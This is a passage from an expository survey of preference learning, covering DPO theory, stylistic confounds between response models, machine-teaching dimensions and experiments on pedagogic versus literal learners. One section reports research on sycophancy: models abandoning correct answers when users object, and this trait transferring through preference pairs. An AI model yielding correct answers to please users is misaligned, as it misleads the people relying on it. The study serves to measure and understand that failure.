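Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most. This conflicts with delta learning less than it seems to, because all of these datasets may lie beyond the point at which a wider gap stops helping. If the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of 1.3 already means that the better response is preferred 79% of the time. The benefit of better preferred responses also depends on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the same improvements added only 0.7 and 2.8 points. Geng and colleagues also saw large differences on AlpacaEval 2, where their learner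 scored 36.1 with Qwen 3B's responses as the preferred ones and 15.8 with Qwen 1.5B's.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two pools, the optimal probability of a response y is proportional to

(preferred(y) / rejected(y))^(1/β) × reference(y)

Here preferred(y) and rejected(y) are the frequencies of y in the two pools, and reference(y) is its probability under the starting model. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the formula reduces to preferred(y), so the learner copies the preferred pool. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferred responses limit how good the learner can become.

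With other settings, the same formula lets the learner go much further. Suppose worked examples appear in 60% of preferred answers, 40% of rejected answers and 50% of the starting model's answers. At β = 1, the optimal policy includes one in 69% of its answers. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it includes one in more than 99.9%. Training normally stops well before this optimum, but the formula explains how a preference for three headings over two could produce 81 headings, and it also applies to differences that nobody meant to teach.

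### Unintended differences between two models

Two language models differ in habits as well as in quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single habit predicts the label when one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |difference in how often the two models show the habit|

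If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

Even if every label is correct, a learner that sees only these pairs can come to penalize something the labeler values, just as the learner that saw only trades of brevity for thoroughness could.

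Curci and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real data. Qwen 3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen 3 0.6B, while the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs in a dataset that drew on many models and an AI judge. For another pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers to GSM8K problems.

Their training results were much worse than those of Geng and colleagues. A small model, OLMo2-1B, gained an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks when trained on the judged data, but lost 0.1 when the responses came from a single pair of models. The two groups used different learners, prompts and response models, so neither result refutes the other. The method may depend on finding two models that differ in quality more than in style.

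Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, without judging individual responses. Compared with using a single pair of models, this increased the average gain for three of four learners, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but training on individually judged responses still worked better.

A difference between two models can also carry over to a model trained on their responses, even when the responses don't show it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Qwen 3 32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the preference stage. Training only on the pairs from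 the two Qwen models raised it to 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the learner giving in did not solve the problem. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Across 15 pairs of response models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the learner's rate. Checking the labels one by one would not have caught the problem, because the preferred responses generally were better.

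### Responses from the model being trained

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes researchers who select pairs by considering only the responses and not the model being trained. Responses that the model would almost never write are a particular problem because DPO measures progress by ratios. Raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion counts as much as raising it from 0.05% to 50%, though only the second change affects what users see. *P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, argues that the training signal for such responses vanishes and that developers should use responses the model might write.

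Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the preferred responses were weaker, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% did no better in either case.

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with a small β is nearly the same as imitating the preferred responses when those responses stay fixed and every rejected response comes from the current learner. In their test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and imitation scored 35.8. The advantage of delta learning over imitation therefore depends on where the rejected responses come from. Rejected responses from a fixed, weaker model give the learner a direction in which to improve, while its own responses mostly show how far it is from the preferred ones.

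A language model's responses are useful candidates for training pairs, but its probabilities are a poor guide to which response is better. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper on imitating individual writing styles, criticizes methods that label the response with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Its analysis suggests that the training loss can improve while the writing gets worse.

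### Close pairs and wide gaps

In most experiments, language models learn better from pairs with a clear difference in quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, into three groups by the gap between AI judges' ratings of the two responses. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group, and the model did better the wider the gap. This may partly be because the preferred responses in the wider-gap pairs were better.

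Unreliable labels may explain another part. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, the rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one. Such conflicts are probably most common when the two responses are close in quality.

The Fisher information result that near-ties are the most informative pairs applies to pairs with the same feature difference. In practice, a pair with a wider quality gap usually has a larger feature difference too, so these findings need not contradict that result. The figures below show the effect of raising the stakes in the two-attribute example while keeping the threshold at 1/2, for a labeler with θ = 21/32 and β = 1.

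| Total points at stake | Accuracy | Information about θ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 69% | 5.4 |
| 15 | 91% | 18.0 |
| 30 | 99% | 8.1 |
| 60 | 99.99% | 0.3 |

When the differences between two responses grow in proportion on every attribute, the most informative pair is one that the labeler gets right about nine times in ten. Near-ties are better only if the responses still differ a great deal and their advantages cancel out, as in the pair with 20 points at stake and a threshold of 5/8, which provides 90.8. Two similar answers from similar models are nearly tied because they differ little on any attribute.

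The Fisher information result also assumes that the labeler's error rate follows the Bradley–Terry formula and that the learner models errors the same way. Labels based on model size instead always favor the larger model's response, so they are uninformative when that response is no better than the smaller model's. A single label per pair also can't record that opinion is split 55 to 45, so DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses as if the preference were certain.

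Pang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on pairs with clear differences, then had it imitate the preferred responses from pairs that were close in quality. This worked better than using DPO throughout. Imitation also makes labeling errors less harmful, because when two responses are almost equally good, and both are better than what the model writes now, either one is worth copying.

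## Shared assumptions between teacher and learner

Suppose the two-attribute labeler has θ = 21/32 and makes no errors. A teacher who has to convince every consistent learner needs two comparisons, with thresholds of 5/8 and 11/16. But if the learner always guesses the lowest θ that fits the labels, the first comparison is enough. It rules out everything below 5/8, and the lowest value left is 21/32. The teacher can convey any other weight in the same way, by showing the pair whose threshold lies just below it. (The lowest weight, 1/32, takes no comparison at all.)

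Now suppose the learner actually guesses the highest value that fits. The teacher shows the same pair and the label is still correct, but the learner settles on 31/32. It would do so whatever the labeler's weight, because none of this teacher's comparisons rules out 31/32. The only change is that the teacher is now wrong about how the learner guesses. A teacher who knew that the learner guessed high would have shown the pair at 11/16 instead.

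The label at 5/8 supplies only 1.4 of the four bits needed to identify θ. The learner infers the other 2.6 from the teacher's choice of pair, since a teacher with a higher target would have shown a pair with a higher threshold. That inference is valid only if the teacher follows the convention the learner relies on.

### Ranking the possible answers

*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this idea to learners that rank all the possible answers and choose the highest-ranked one that fits the labels. "Preference" here means the learner's ranking, not the labeler's taste. The teacher has to rule out only the other answers that the learner does not rank below the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples this takes for the hardest target, under the ranking that makes that number smallest.

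For the sixteen weights, it is 1. The saving is much larger for the class of labelers who prefer the shorter answer on 1,000 topics with at most one exception, which has a teaching dimension of 1,000. If the learner assumes there is no exception until it sees one, the teacher needs at most one comparison, which shows the exception if there is one.

A ranking can also let a teacher convey a continuous weight exactly, which otherwise takes infinitely many comparisons. The learner again guesses the lowest weight that fits, and the teacher shows a pair whose threshold is exactly θ. The labeler is indifferent between the two options, so everyone has to know that the labeler breaks ties by picking the one with more of A. Gao and colleagues also prove that six examples are enough to teach any half-space in any number of dimensions. A linear reward splits all possible feature differences into two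 half-spaces, so six comparisons could convey the direction of its weights for any number of attributes. The learner would need the right ranking, and the teacher would have to be able to construct any pair.

Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced in 2011, derives a ranking from the class itself. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, describe the procedure:

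1. Find the targets with the smallest teaching sets and remove them from the class.
2. Work out the teaching sets again for the targets that remain, which now have fewer rivals, and remove the easiest of those.
3. Continue until the class is empty.

The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set this procedure needs at any step. Among the sixteen weights, 1/32 and 31/32 can each be taught with one comparison. Once those are removed, 3/32 and 29/32 become the extremes and also need one each. The same holds at every step toward the middle, so the dimension is 1. The learner picks the consistent weight that the procedure removed last, the one closest to 1/2. The pair at 5/8 therefore teaches this learner 21/32 too. Teacher and learner can work out the ranking separately, provided that both know the class and use this procedure.

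For finite classes, the recursive and preference-based dimensions are always equal, as Gao and colleagues show.

### When a convention becomes a code

If a teacher and learner could agree on any code, one example would almost always be enough to identify the target. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a code in which the first example stands for the first target, the second for the second, and so on.

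Most of the theory excludes such tricks with a rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The labels must be correct, and a learner that has identified the target from its teaching set must keep that answer when it receives more correct labels.

Suppose the teacher and learner agree that a pair with threshold 1/4 stands for θ = 21/32 and a pair with threshold 1/2 stands for θ = 25/32. Labelers with either weight choose the option with more of A in both pairs, so a learner that sees both pairs gets the same labels in either case. The rule would require it to answer 21/32 when the pair at 1/2 is the extra one, and 25/32 when the pair at 1/4 is. No learner can do both, so the rule forbids this code. A learner that guesses the lowest value that fits its labels avoids this conflict. If it guesses 21/32 and that is the true weight, further correct labels never rule it out, so it remains the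 lowest value that fits.

Some codes satisfy the rule. For example, the pair with the fifth-lowest threshold, 5/16, can stand for the fifth-lowest weight, 9/32, with the other pairs and weights matched by rank in the same way. A truthful label shows that θ is below 5/16, and 9/32 is the highest weight below 5/16, so using this code is the same as teaching a learner that guesses the highest weight the label allows. Gao and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted definition of a coding trick, partly because all teaching of this kind involves some decoding.

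### Non-clashing teaching

Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked out the fewest examples that the Goldman–Mathias rule allows. Two targets clash if each one's teaching set also fits the other target. In non-clashing teaching, the teacher may assign each target any correctly labeled teaching set, as long as no two targets clash. The non-clashing teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set when the sets are chosen to make that size as small as possible.

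A short proof shows that this is optimal. If two targets clash, all the examples from both teaching sets fit both targets, so the rule would require the learner to give two answers at once. If no two targets clash, the learner can look for a target that fits all the labels and whose whole teaching set is among the examples it has seen, and at most one target will meet both conditions.

Take the labelers who cover every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Recursive teaching needs ten labels to identify one of these 1,024 labelers, but non-clashing teaching needs only five. The teacher groups the questions in twos and uses one label for each group:

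| Answers to questions 1 and 2 | What the teacher shows |
|---|---|
| No, no | "No" to question 1 |
| Yes, no | "No" to question 2 |
| No, yes | "Yes" to question 2 |
| Yes, yes | "Yes" to question 1 |

The label supplies one bit and the choice of question supplies the other. Five labels is also the minimum average size of a teaching set. When two labelers differ on only one question, at least one of their teaching sets has to include it, and counting all such cases gives this minimum.

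Non-clashing teaching relies heavily on the learner knowing the teacher's method. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a class of four targets. In a preference version, four topics form a circle, and each of four labelers prefers the longer answer on two neighboring topics and the shorter answer on the others. One teacher identifies a labeler by giving their label on the first of the two neighboring topics, going clockwise, and another uses the second. Both methods need only one label and satisfy the non-clashing rule. But if the learner expects the first method and the teacher uses the second, the learner infers the wrong labeler from a correct label and makes wrong predictions on two of the four topics.

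Fallat and colleagues regard the information needed to tell the two methods apart as a form of collusion that the Goldman–Mathias rule does not prevent. Under their stricter rule, no other valid teacher may use the same collection of teaching sets to mean different targets. The best possible method for a finite class is then preference-based teaching, which takes two labels here.

The stricter rule does not prevent the failure described at the start of this section. The teacher for low guessers and the teacher for high guessers use different labeled comparisons, so a learner that knew about both could tell which one was teaching it. But a learner that always guesses high still gets the answer wrong.

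### Warmuth's class

The recursive and non-clashing measures differ on a class discovered by the learning theorist Manfred Warmuth. In terms of preferences, the class consists of ten labelers, each of whom prefers either the longer or the shorter answer on each of five topics. The teaching sets below come from *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

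| Labeler | Prefers the longer answer on | Topics shown, standard or recursive teaching | Topics shown, non-clashing teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 5 |
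| 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3 |

Labels on any two topics always match at least two labelers, so every labeler needs a teaching set of three labels. Recursive teaching doesn't help, because it starts by removing the easiest labeler to identify, and even that one takes three labels. The teaching dimension and the recursive teaching dimension are therefore both 3.

The non-clashing dimension is 2, and each of the ten possible pairs of topics stands for one labeler. If the labeler prefers longer answers on topics 2 and 4, both labeler 6 and labeler 9 fit, and the learner has to choose 6. If the topics are 2 and 5, it has to choose 9 over 7. Other pairs require it to choose 7 over 10, 10 over 8, and 8 over 6. These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking of the labelers could produce them.

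The VC dimension is also 2. All four combinations of preferences occur on any two topics, but no three topics have all eight. If the five topics are arranged in a circle, nobody prefers the longer answer on three in a row, and nobody prefers the shorter answer on three that are not in a row.

### Sequential teaching

In all these methods, the teacher gives the learner all the examples at once, and their order does not matter. In sequential teaching, the learner makes a new guess after each label, and the teacher sees that guess before choosing the next example. The learner's ranking can depend on its current guess.

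Suppose a learner keeps its current θ if it still fits the comparisons and otherwise moves to the nearest value that does. If it starts at 15/32, the pair at 5/8 moves it to 21/32. If it starts at 31/32, that pair changes nothing, but a teacher who sees the learner's guess can then show the pair at 11/16, which moves it down to 21/32. Seeing the guess would also help the teacher who expects low guesses teach the learner that guesses high. If the learner answered 31/32, the teacher would notice the error and could correct it with one more comparison.

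Mansouri and colleagues prove that for any finite class, some sequential learner can be taught every target with at most as many examples as the VC dimension. The learner's ranking depends on both its current guess and the set of answers that still fit. The proof constructs it as follows:

1. Find a set of examples that tells all members of the class apart and contains none that is redundant.
2. Divide the members other than the current guess into groups, one for each example in the set. Everyone in a group disagrees with the current guess on that group's example, and each group has a lower VC dimension than the whole class.
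3. Show the example for the target's group. Its label contradicts the current guess, so the learner moves to a member of that group.
4. Repeat within the group. Each round lowers the VC dimension by at least one, and when it reaches zero, only the target is left.

The learner has to know the groups in advance, so the theorem describes how teachable a purpose-built learner can be and doesn't apply to whatever learner a developer already has.

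It also depends on a looser rule against collusion. Mansouri and colleagues describe a sequential learner for Warmuth's class that needs only one label. The five topics and two possible labels make ten labeled examples, one for each labeler. "Longer" on topic 1 stands for labeler 1, and "shorter" on topic 5 stands for labeler 8. Both labels are true of both labelers, so a learner that receives both settles on the labeler that the first label stands for. The sequential rule permits this because the learner never abandons an answer that still fits, but the Goldman–Mathias rule would forbid it in a batch.

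Such codes can't make the number of teaching examples arbitrarily small. Mansouri and colleagues show that for a class that covers every combination of answers to d questions, even the best sequential learner of this kind needs on the order of d/log d examples.

### How the measures compare with VC dimension

The VC dimension does not limit the standard teaching dimension, so theorists have looked for a measure of teaching that it does limit.

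| Class | Teaching dimension | Recursive | Non-clashing | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one exception in 1,000 topics | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four labelers on a circle of topics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All answers to ten questions | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Warmuth's ten labelers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Hu and colleagues prove that the recursive dimension of a finite class with VC dimension d is at most

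39.3752d² − 3.6330d

The bound is probably far from tight. For rankings of ten items, where d = 9, it allows about 3,157 comparisons, although nine are enough. The recursive dimension is 5/3 of the VC dimension in the worst known classes, and it is almost always smaller than the VC dimension in large classes drawn at random. Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether the recursive dimension is always at most a constant multiple of d. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) still treats this as a conjecture.

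The non-clashing dimension never exceeds the recursive one, so the same quadratic bound applies to it. No one has found a class in which it exceeds the VC dimension, or proved that no such class exists. Khazaliya and Kuske list the question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026). They settle it for one family, in which each target is a point in a planar network together with its neighbors. Two examples are always enough to teach a target in this family.

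*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, a preprint from March 2026, offers a general proof, but the argument fails. The proof removes targets in rounds and assumes that in each round d labels, where d is the VC dimension, can distinguish a target from all those that remain. That would make the recursive teaching dimension at most d. Warmuth's class is a counterexample because its VC dimension is 2, but two labels are not enough to remove even the first target.

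There has been more progress on the related problem of sample compression. Someone with a set of correctly labeled examples passes on only a few of them, perhaps with a short string of bits, and the recipient must reconstruct all the labels. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of examples required grows no faster than d² log² d, however large the original set. The best previous bound for all classes was exponential in d. Cogentic, a system of AI agents at Google, found the proof autonomously.

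In this scheme, the sender and recipient share a fixed ordering of the class, and any ordering works. Most of the examples need no labels, because the recipient uses them only to determine which members of the class to consider. The result does not settle the teaching questions, since the recipient only has to reproduce the labels in the set, not identify the target. But it fits a developer with an existing preference dataset better than a theorem about a teacher who can use any comparison does.

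### What carries over to preference learning

Practical learners also have built-in defaults. A maximum-margin learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the comparisons, and DPO is biased toward the reference policy. A teacher who knows the learner's default can skip the comparisons it makes unnecessary.

The specific numbers carry over less well. Most of these theorems are about finite classes, and nobody can list the reward functions that a large neural network might represent. Even for a class that one can list, finding the best teaching sets may be impractical. Checking whether the recursive dimension is 1 takes time proportional to the size of the problem, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that checking whether the non-clashing dimension is 1 is NP-hard. *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) shows that the time required grows exponentially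 with the size of the graph that represents the class, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

The theorems also assume error-free labels. The Goldman–Mathias rule ensures that additional correct labels don't change the learner's answer, but it doesn't protect against a wrong label. If the label at 5/8 is wrong, the learner that guesses low settles on 1/32.

Finally, the teacher and learner have to share a convention. In their extended paper (2020), Mansouri and colleagues assume that the teacher has full information about the learner, and they mention other work on teachers who know less. In most preference datasets, nobody chose the pairs to suit the learner's default, so a default designed for teaching does harm. Suppose the labeler's θ is 21/32 (0.66) and the learner gets one error-free comparison with a random threshold. A learner that guesses the lowest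 remaining value ends up at 0.26 on average, while one that takes the average of the remaining values ends up at 0.58.

A teacher who is unsure of the learner's default can use a standard teaching set, which works for every consistent learner. For the sixteen weights, this requires one extra comparison. For the labelers with at most one exception, it can require 1,000, so it would be worth finding out what the learner assumes in that case. People who teach each other rarely agree on a fixed convention, and models of how they cooperate use probabilities instead.

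## Labelers who try to teach and learners who expect it

A person who keeps to the pavement beside a lawn may know the grass is off limits, or may have picked that route at random. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use this example to show how much the meaning of an action depends on what the person is trying to do. They call people literal if they just act on a preference, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will inform a learner. A literal learner assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes that they are pedagogic.

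### One round of cooperative inference

Suppose the learner knows that the pavement is fine, thinks the grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits, and watches a person make one trip. A literal person always takes the pavement if the grass is off limits and is equally likely to take either route if the grass is fine.

Cooperative inference works out how a pedagogic person and a pedagogic learner would behave by applying two rules in turn:

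learner's belief in r after seeing d ∝ person's chance of choosing d if r is true

person's next chance of choosing d if r is true ∝ learner's belief in r after seeing d

Here r is a possible reward function, d is a demonstration, and ∝ means "proportional to". After each step, the numbers must be scaled to add up to 1.

Applying the first rule to the literal person gives the literal learner. If this learner sees someone on the grass, it becomes certain that the grass is fine. Seeing someone on the pavement has a probability of 1/2 if the grass is fine and 1 if it is not, so the learner then believes the grass is fine with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1), or 1/3.

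The second rule gives the pedagogic person. If the grass is fine, the learner would assign the truth a probability of 1 after seeing the person walk on the grass, but only 1/3 after seeing them take the pavement. The person therefore walks on the grass 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 of the time. Applying the first rule again gives the pedagogic learner.

| Round | Chance of taking the pavement if the grass is fine | Learner's belief that the grass is fine after seeing someone on the pavement |
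|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| One more round | 1/6 | 1/7 |

With further rounds, both numbers approach zero. The two routes then form a code in which grass means "fine" and pavement means "off limits".

In the two-attribute example, the same calculation produces a learner that favors the lowest weight that fits but, unlike the learner that simply guesses that weight, still gives the higher ones some probability. Suppose a labeler picks a pair at one of the fifteen thresholds and labels it correctly. If the pair is at 5/8 and the label favors more of A, a literal learner gives each of the six remaining weights a probability of 17%. After one round of cooperative inference, the learner gives 22% to 21/32 and only 9% to 31/32, because a labeler with the higher weight would probably have picked a pair with a higher threshold.

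### The four pairings

The case for learners who expect to be taught comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. They treat learning as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The person gains by revealing it, and the robot gains by treating the person's actions as attempts to do so.

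These gains depend on whether the person is actually teaching. In the lawn example, the learner needs one bit of information to be certain. If we score the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, its average score shows how much of that bit it gains.

| Person | Learner | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.55 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.51 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.31 |
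| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.26 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings come in this order in any game where the person and the learner share a payoff, although some may tie. The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic learner is the best possible learner for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as the literal learner does.
2. A pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal learner as a literal person does. This is an assumption, and it allows for people who teach imperfectly as long as their efforts don't backfire.
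3. The literal learner is the best possible learner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as the pedagogic learner does.

The worst pairing is therefore a learner that expects teaching and a person who isn't teaching. When this learner sees someone on the pavement, it becomes 80% sure the grass is off limits, but the evidence justifies only 67%.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal learner is the safer choice. That follows if the aim is to avoid the worst case, since the literal learner never gains less than 0.31 bits in the example. But the pedagogic learner does better on average if more than about 57% of people teach, because it gains about 0.04 bits more than the literal learner with people who teach and 0.05 bits less with people who don't. The person's behavior matters much more than the learner's assumption, since a person who starts teaching adds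 0.20 bits even with a literal learner.

### How people demonstrate when they teach

People act differently when they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 60 recruits each, in which some people did a task and others showed a partner how to do it. In one experiment, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. For two of the goals, one route made the person's destination clearer than the others did. People who were showing took that route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

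In the other experiment, participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Every participant played under all eight, knowing each time which colors were safe. Those in the showing group also earned whatever a later participant won after watching them.

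People who were showing stepped on a wider range of safe colors and often walked in loops to communicate. They won about as many points as people who were only doing the task, but revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard algorithm that assumes people are only doing the task. It recovered the reward more accurately from the people who were showing. This supports the second step of Milli and Dragan's proof, at least for this task.

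### When the learner expects teaching

Milli and Dragan used the data from the colored-tile experiment to test all four pairings. Their literal learner assumed that people mostly choose actions that earn more points. Their pedagogic learner assumed that people also value actions that increase a literal learner's belief in the true reward. Each learner guessed which of the eight reward functions was true, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

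As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner was least accurate with people who were only doing the task. It should have beaten the literal learner with people who were trying to teach, but the literal learner did at least as well, with a lead that was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner was ahead in simulations where artificial people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real people did not follow that model exactly.

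One explanation is that people who try to teach do so only some of the time. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%. When they instead gave each action a 50% chance of following the pedagogic model, its accuracy was 97%, but this fell to 90% when that chance varied between people as much as it did in the data. The literal learner's accuracy hardly changed in any of these simulations.

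This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic learner more.

### Why better predictions may not help

A learner with a more accurate model of people was no more accurate about the reward. Its model, a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, predicted the teachers' actions far better than either did alone.

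Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose there are two possible rewards, X and Y, and a person takes one of three actions. The observed counts are as follows.

| True reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another is the same for X, but for Y it wrongly gives action 2 a probability of 2/3 and action 3 a probability of 1/3. The observed actions are four times as likely under the exact model. However, only action 2 leaves any doubt about the reward, and under the exact model it is equally good evidence for X and Y. The inaccurate model gives Y a probability of 2/3 after action 2, which happens to match how often Y was true in those cases. It therefore assigns a higher probability to the full list of true rewards, 0.148 against 0.125.

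The example works because the learner has a wrong prior. The learner assumes that X and Y are equally common, but Y occurs twice as often in these data, and the second model's error makes up for this. With the right prior, the exact model would do just as well. A wrong prior can't be what went wrong in the experiment, where the eight rewards were equally common.

A more likely reason is that predicting people well requires giving a high probability to what they do under the true reward, while inferring the reward requires getting right how much likelier an action is under one reward than under another. A model could predict people better by capturing habits they show under every reward, and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one reward from another.

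### When people expect teaching

Human learners seem better at handling the expectation of being taught. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that a teacher's examples work best when the learner knows they were chosen for teaching.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed all 464 demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment to new participants, who judged which colors were safe. They told half the observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer. When the demonstrator really was trying to show the answer, the odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times higher. Telling observers to expect this multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which was barely statistically significant.

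The benefit of expecting to be taught did not detectably depend on whether the demonstrator was actually teaching, but Milli and Dragan's pedagogic learner did badly with people who weren't teaching. Perhaps the human observers combined the instruction with their own judgment of what the demonstrator was doing, or just paid closer attention. In both studies, the demonstrator's effort to teach mattered more than the learner's expectation of being taught.

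### Whether people choose good examples

Teaching with labeled examples seems to come less naturally. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable, labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable", and then showed the robot as few as they thought necessary. (The robot wasn't learning anything, but the participants didn't know that.)

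This is the same kind of problem as teaching θ, and the two photographs closest to the boundary, one on each side, are enough. People used about eight on average, and nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most of those who explained their choice said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

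Khan and colleagues show that this could be sensible if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose the learner considers ten features, only one of which is relevant, and picks at random among the one-feature rules that fit. Two objects close to the boundary hardly differ on the relevant feature but probably differ a lot on the others. Nearly every rule that fits then uses the wrong feature, and the learner does no better than chance. If the two objects come from opposite ends, more of the rules that fit use the right feature, and the expected error falls from 50% to about 44%.

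Further examples quickly rule out the irrelevant features, so the teacher should move toward the boundary. On a scale from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, the best first pair is at about 0.06 and 0.94, and the best third pair is at about 0.30 and 0.70. If the examples have only one feature, the teacher should start at the boundary. Fourteen participants began with contrasting examples and worked inward, but another fourteen mostly moved from one end of the ruler to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. The theory doesn't explain the last two strategies, and the experiment didn't test whether people start with clear examples for the reason the theory gives.

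### Teaching people to teach

Instructions can help a great deal. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had 160 people teach a program to recognize a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, and up to 14 other features were irrelevant. This is a version of Goldman and Kearns's checklist problem. Four examples are enough to teach it: two angry faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, then one face with only the eyebrows wrong and one with only the mouth wrong.

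Half of the participants received step-by-step instructions for building such a set, and the others had only the promise of a bonus for the best teacher.

| Result | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the target exactly | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Used the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Learner's accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The learner answered "not sure" unless every rule that still fit the examples gave the same answer, and this counted against its accuracy. Many people without instructions changed one irrelevant feature at a time, which would be easier for a human pupil to follow but uses more examples than this program needs. Even with instructions, people struggled to remember which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest having the person provide the first two faces and the learner then ask about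 the remaining features one by one, which would take no more examples than the best teacher needs.

In three smaller experiments, people received only general advice, such as showing faces that were almost angry. The advice also helped, though less than step-by-step instructions did on the same task. When the task was to pick out photographs of polar bears, advice sped up learning at first, but people without it caught up.

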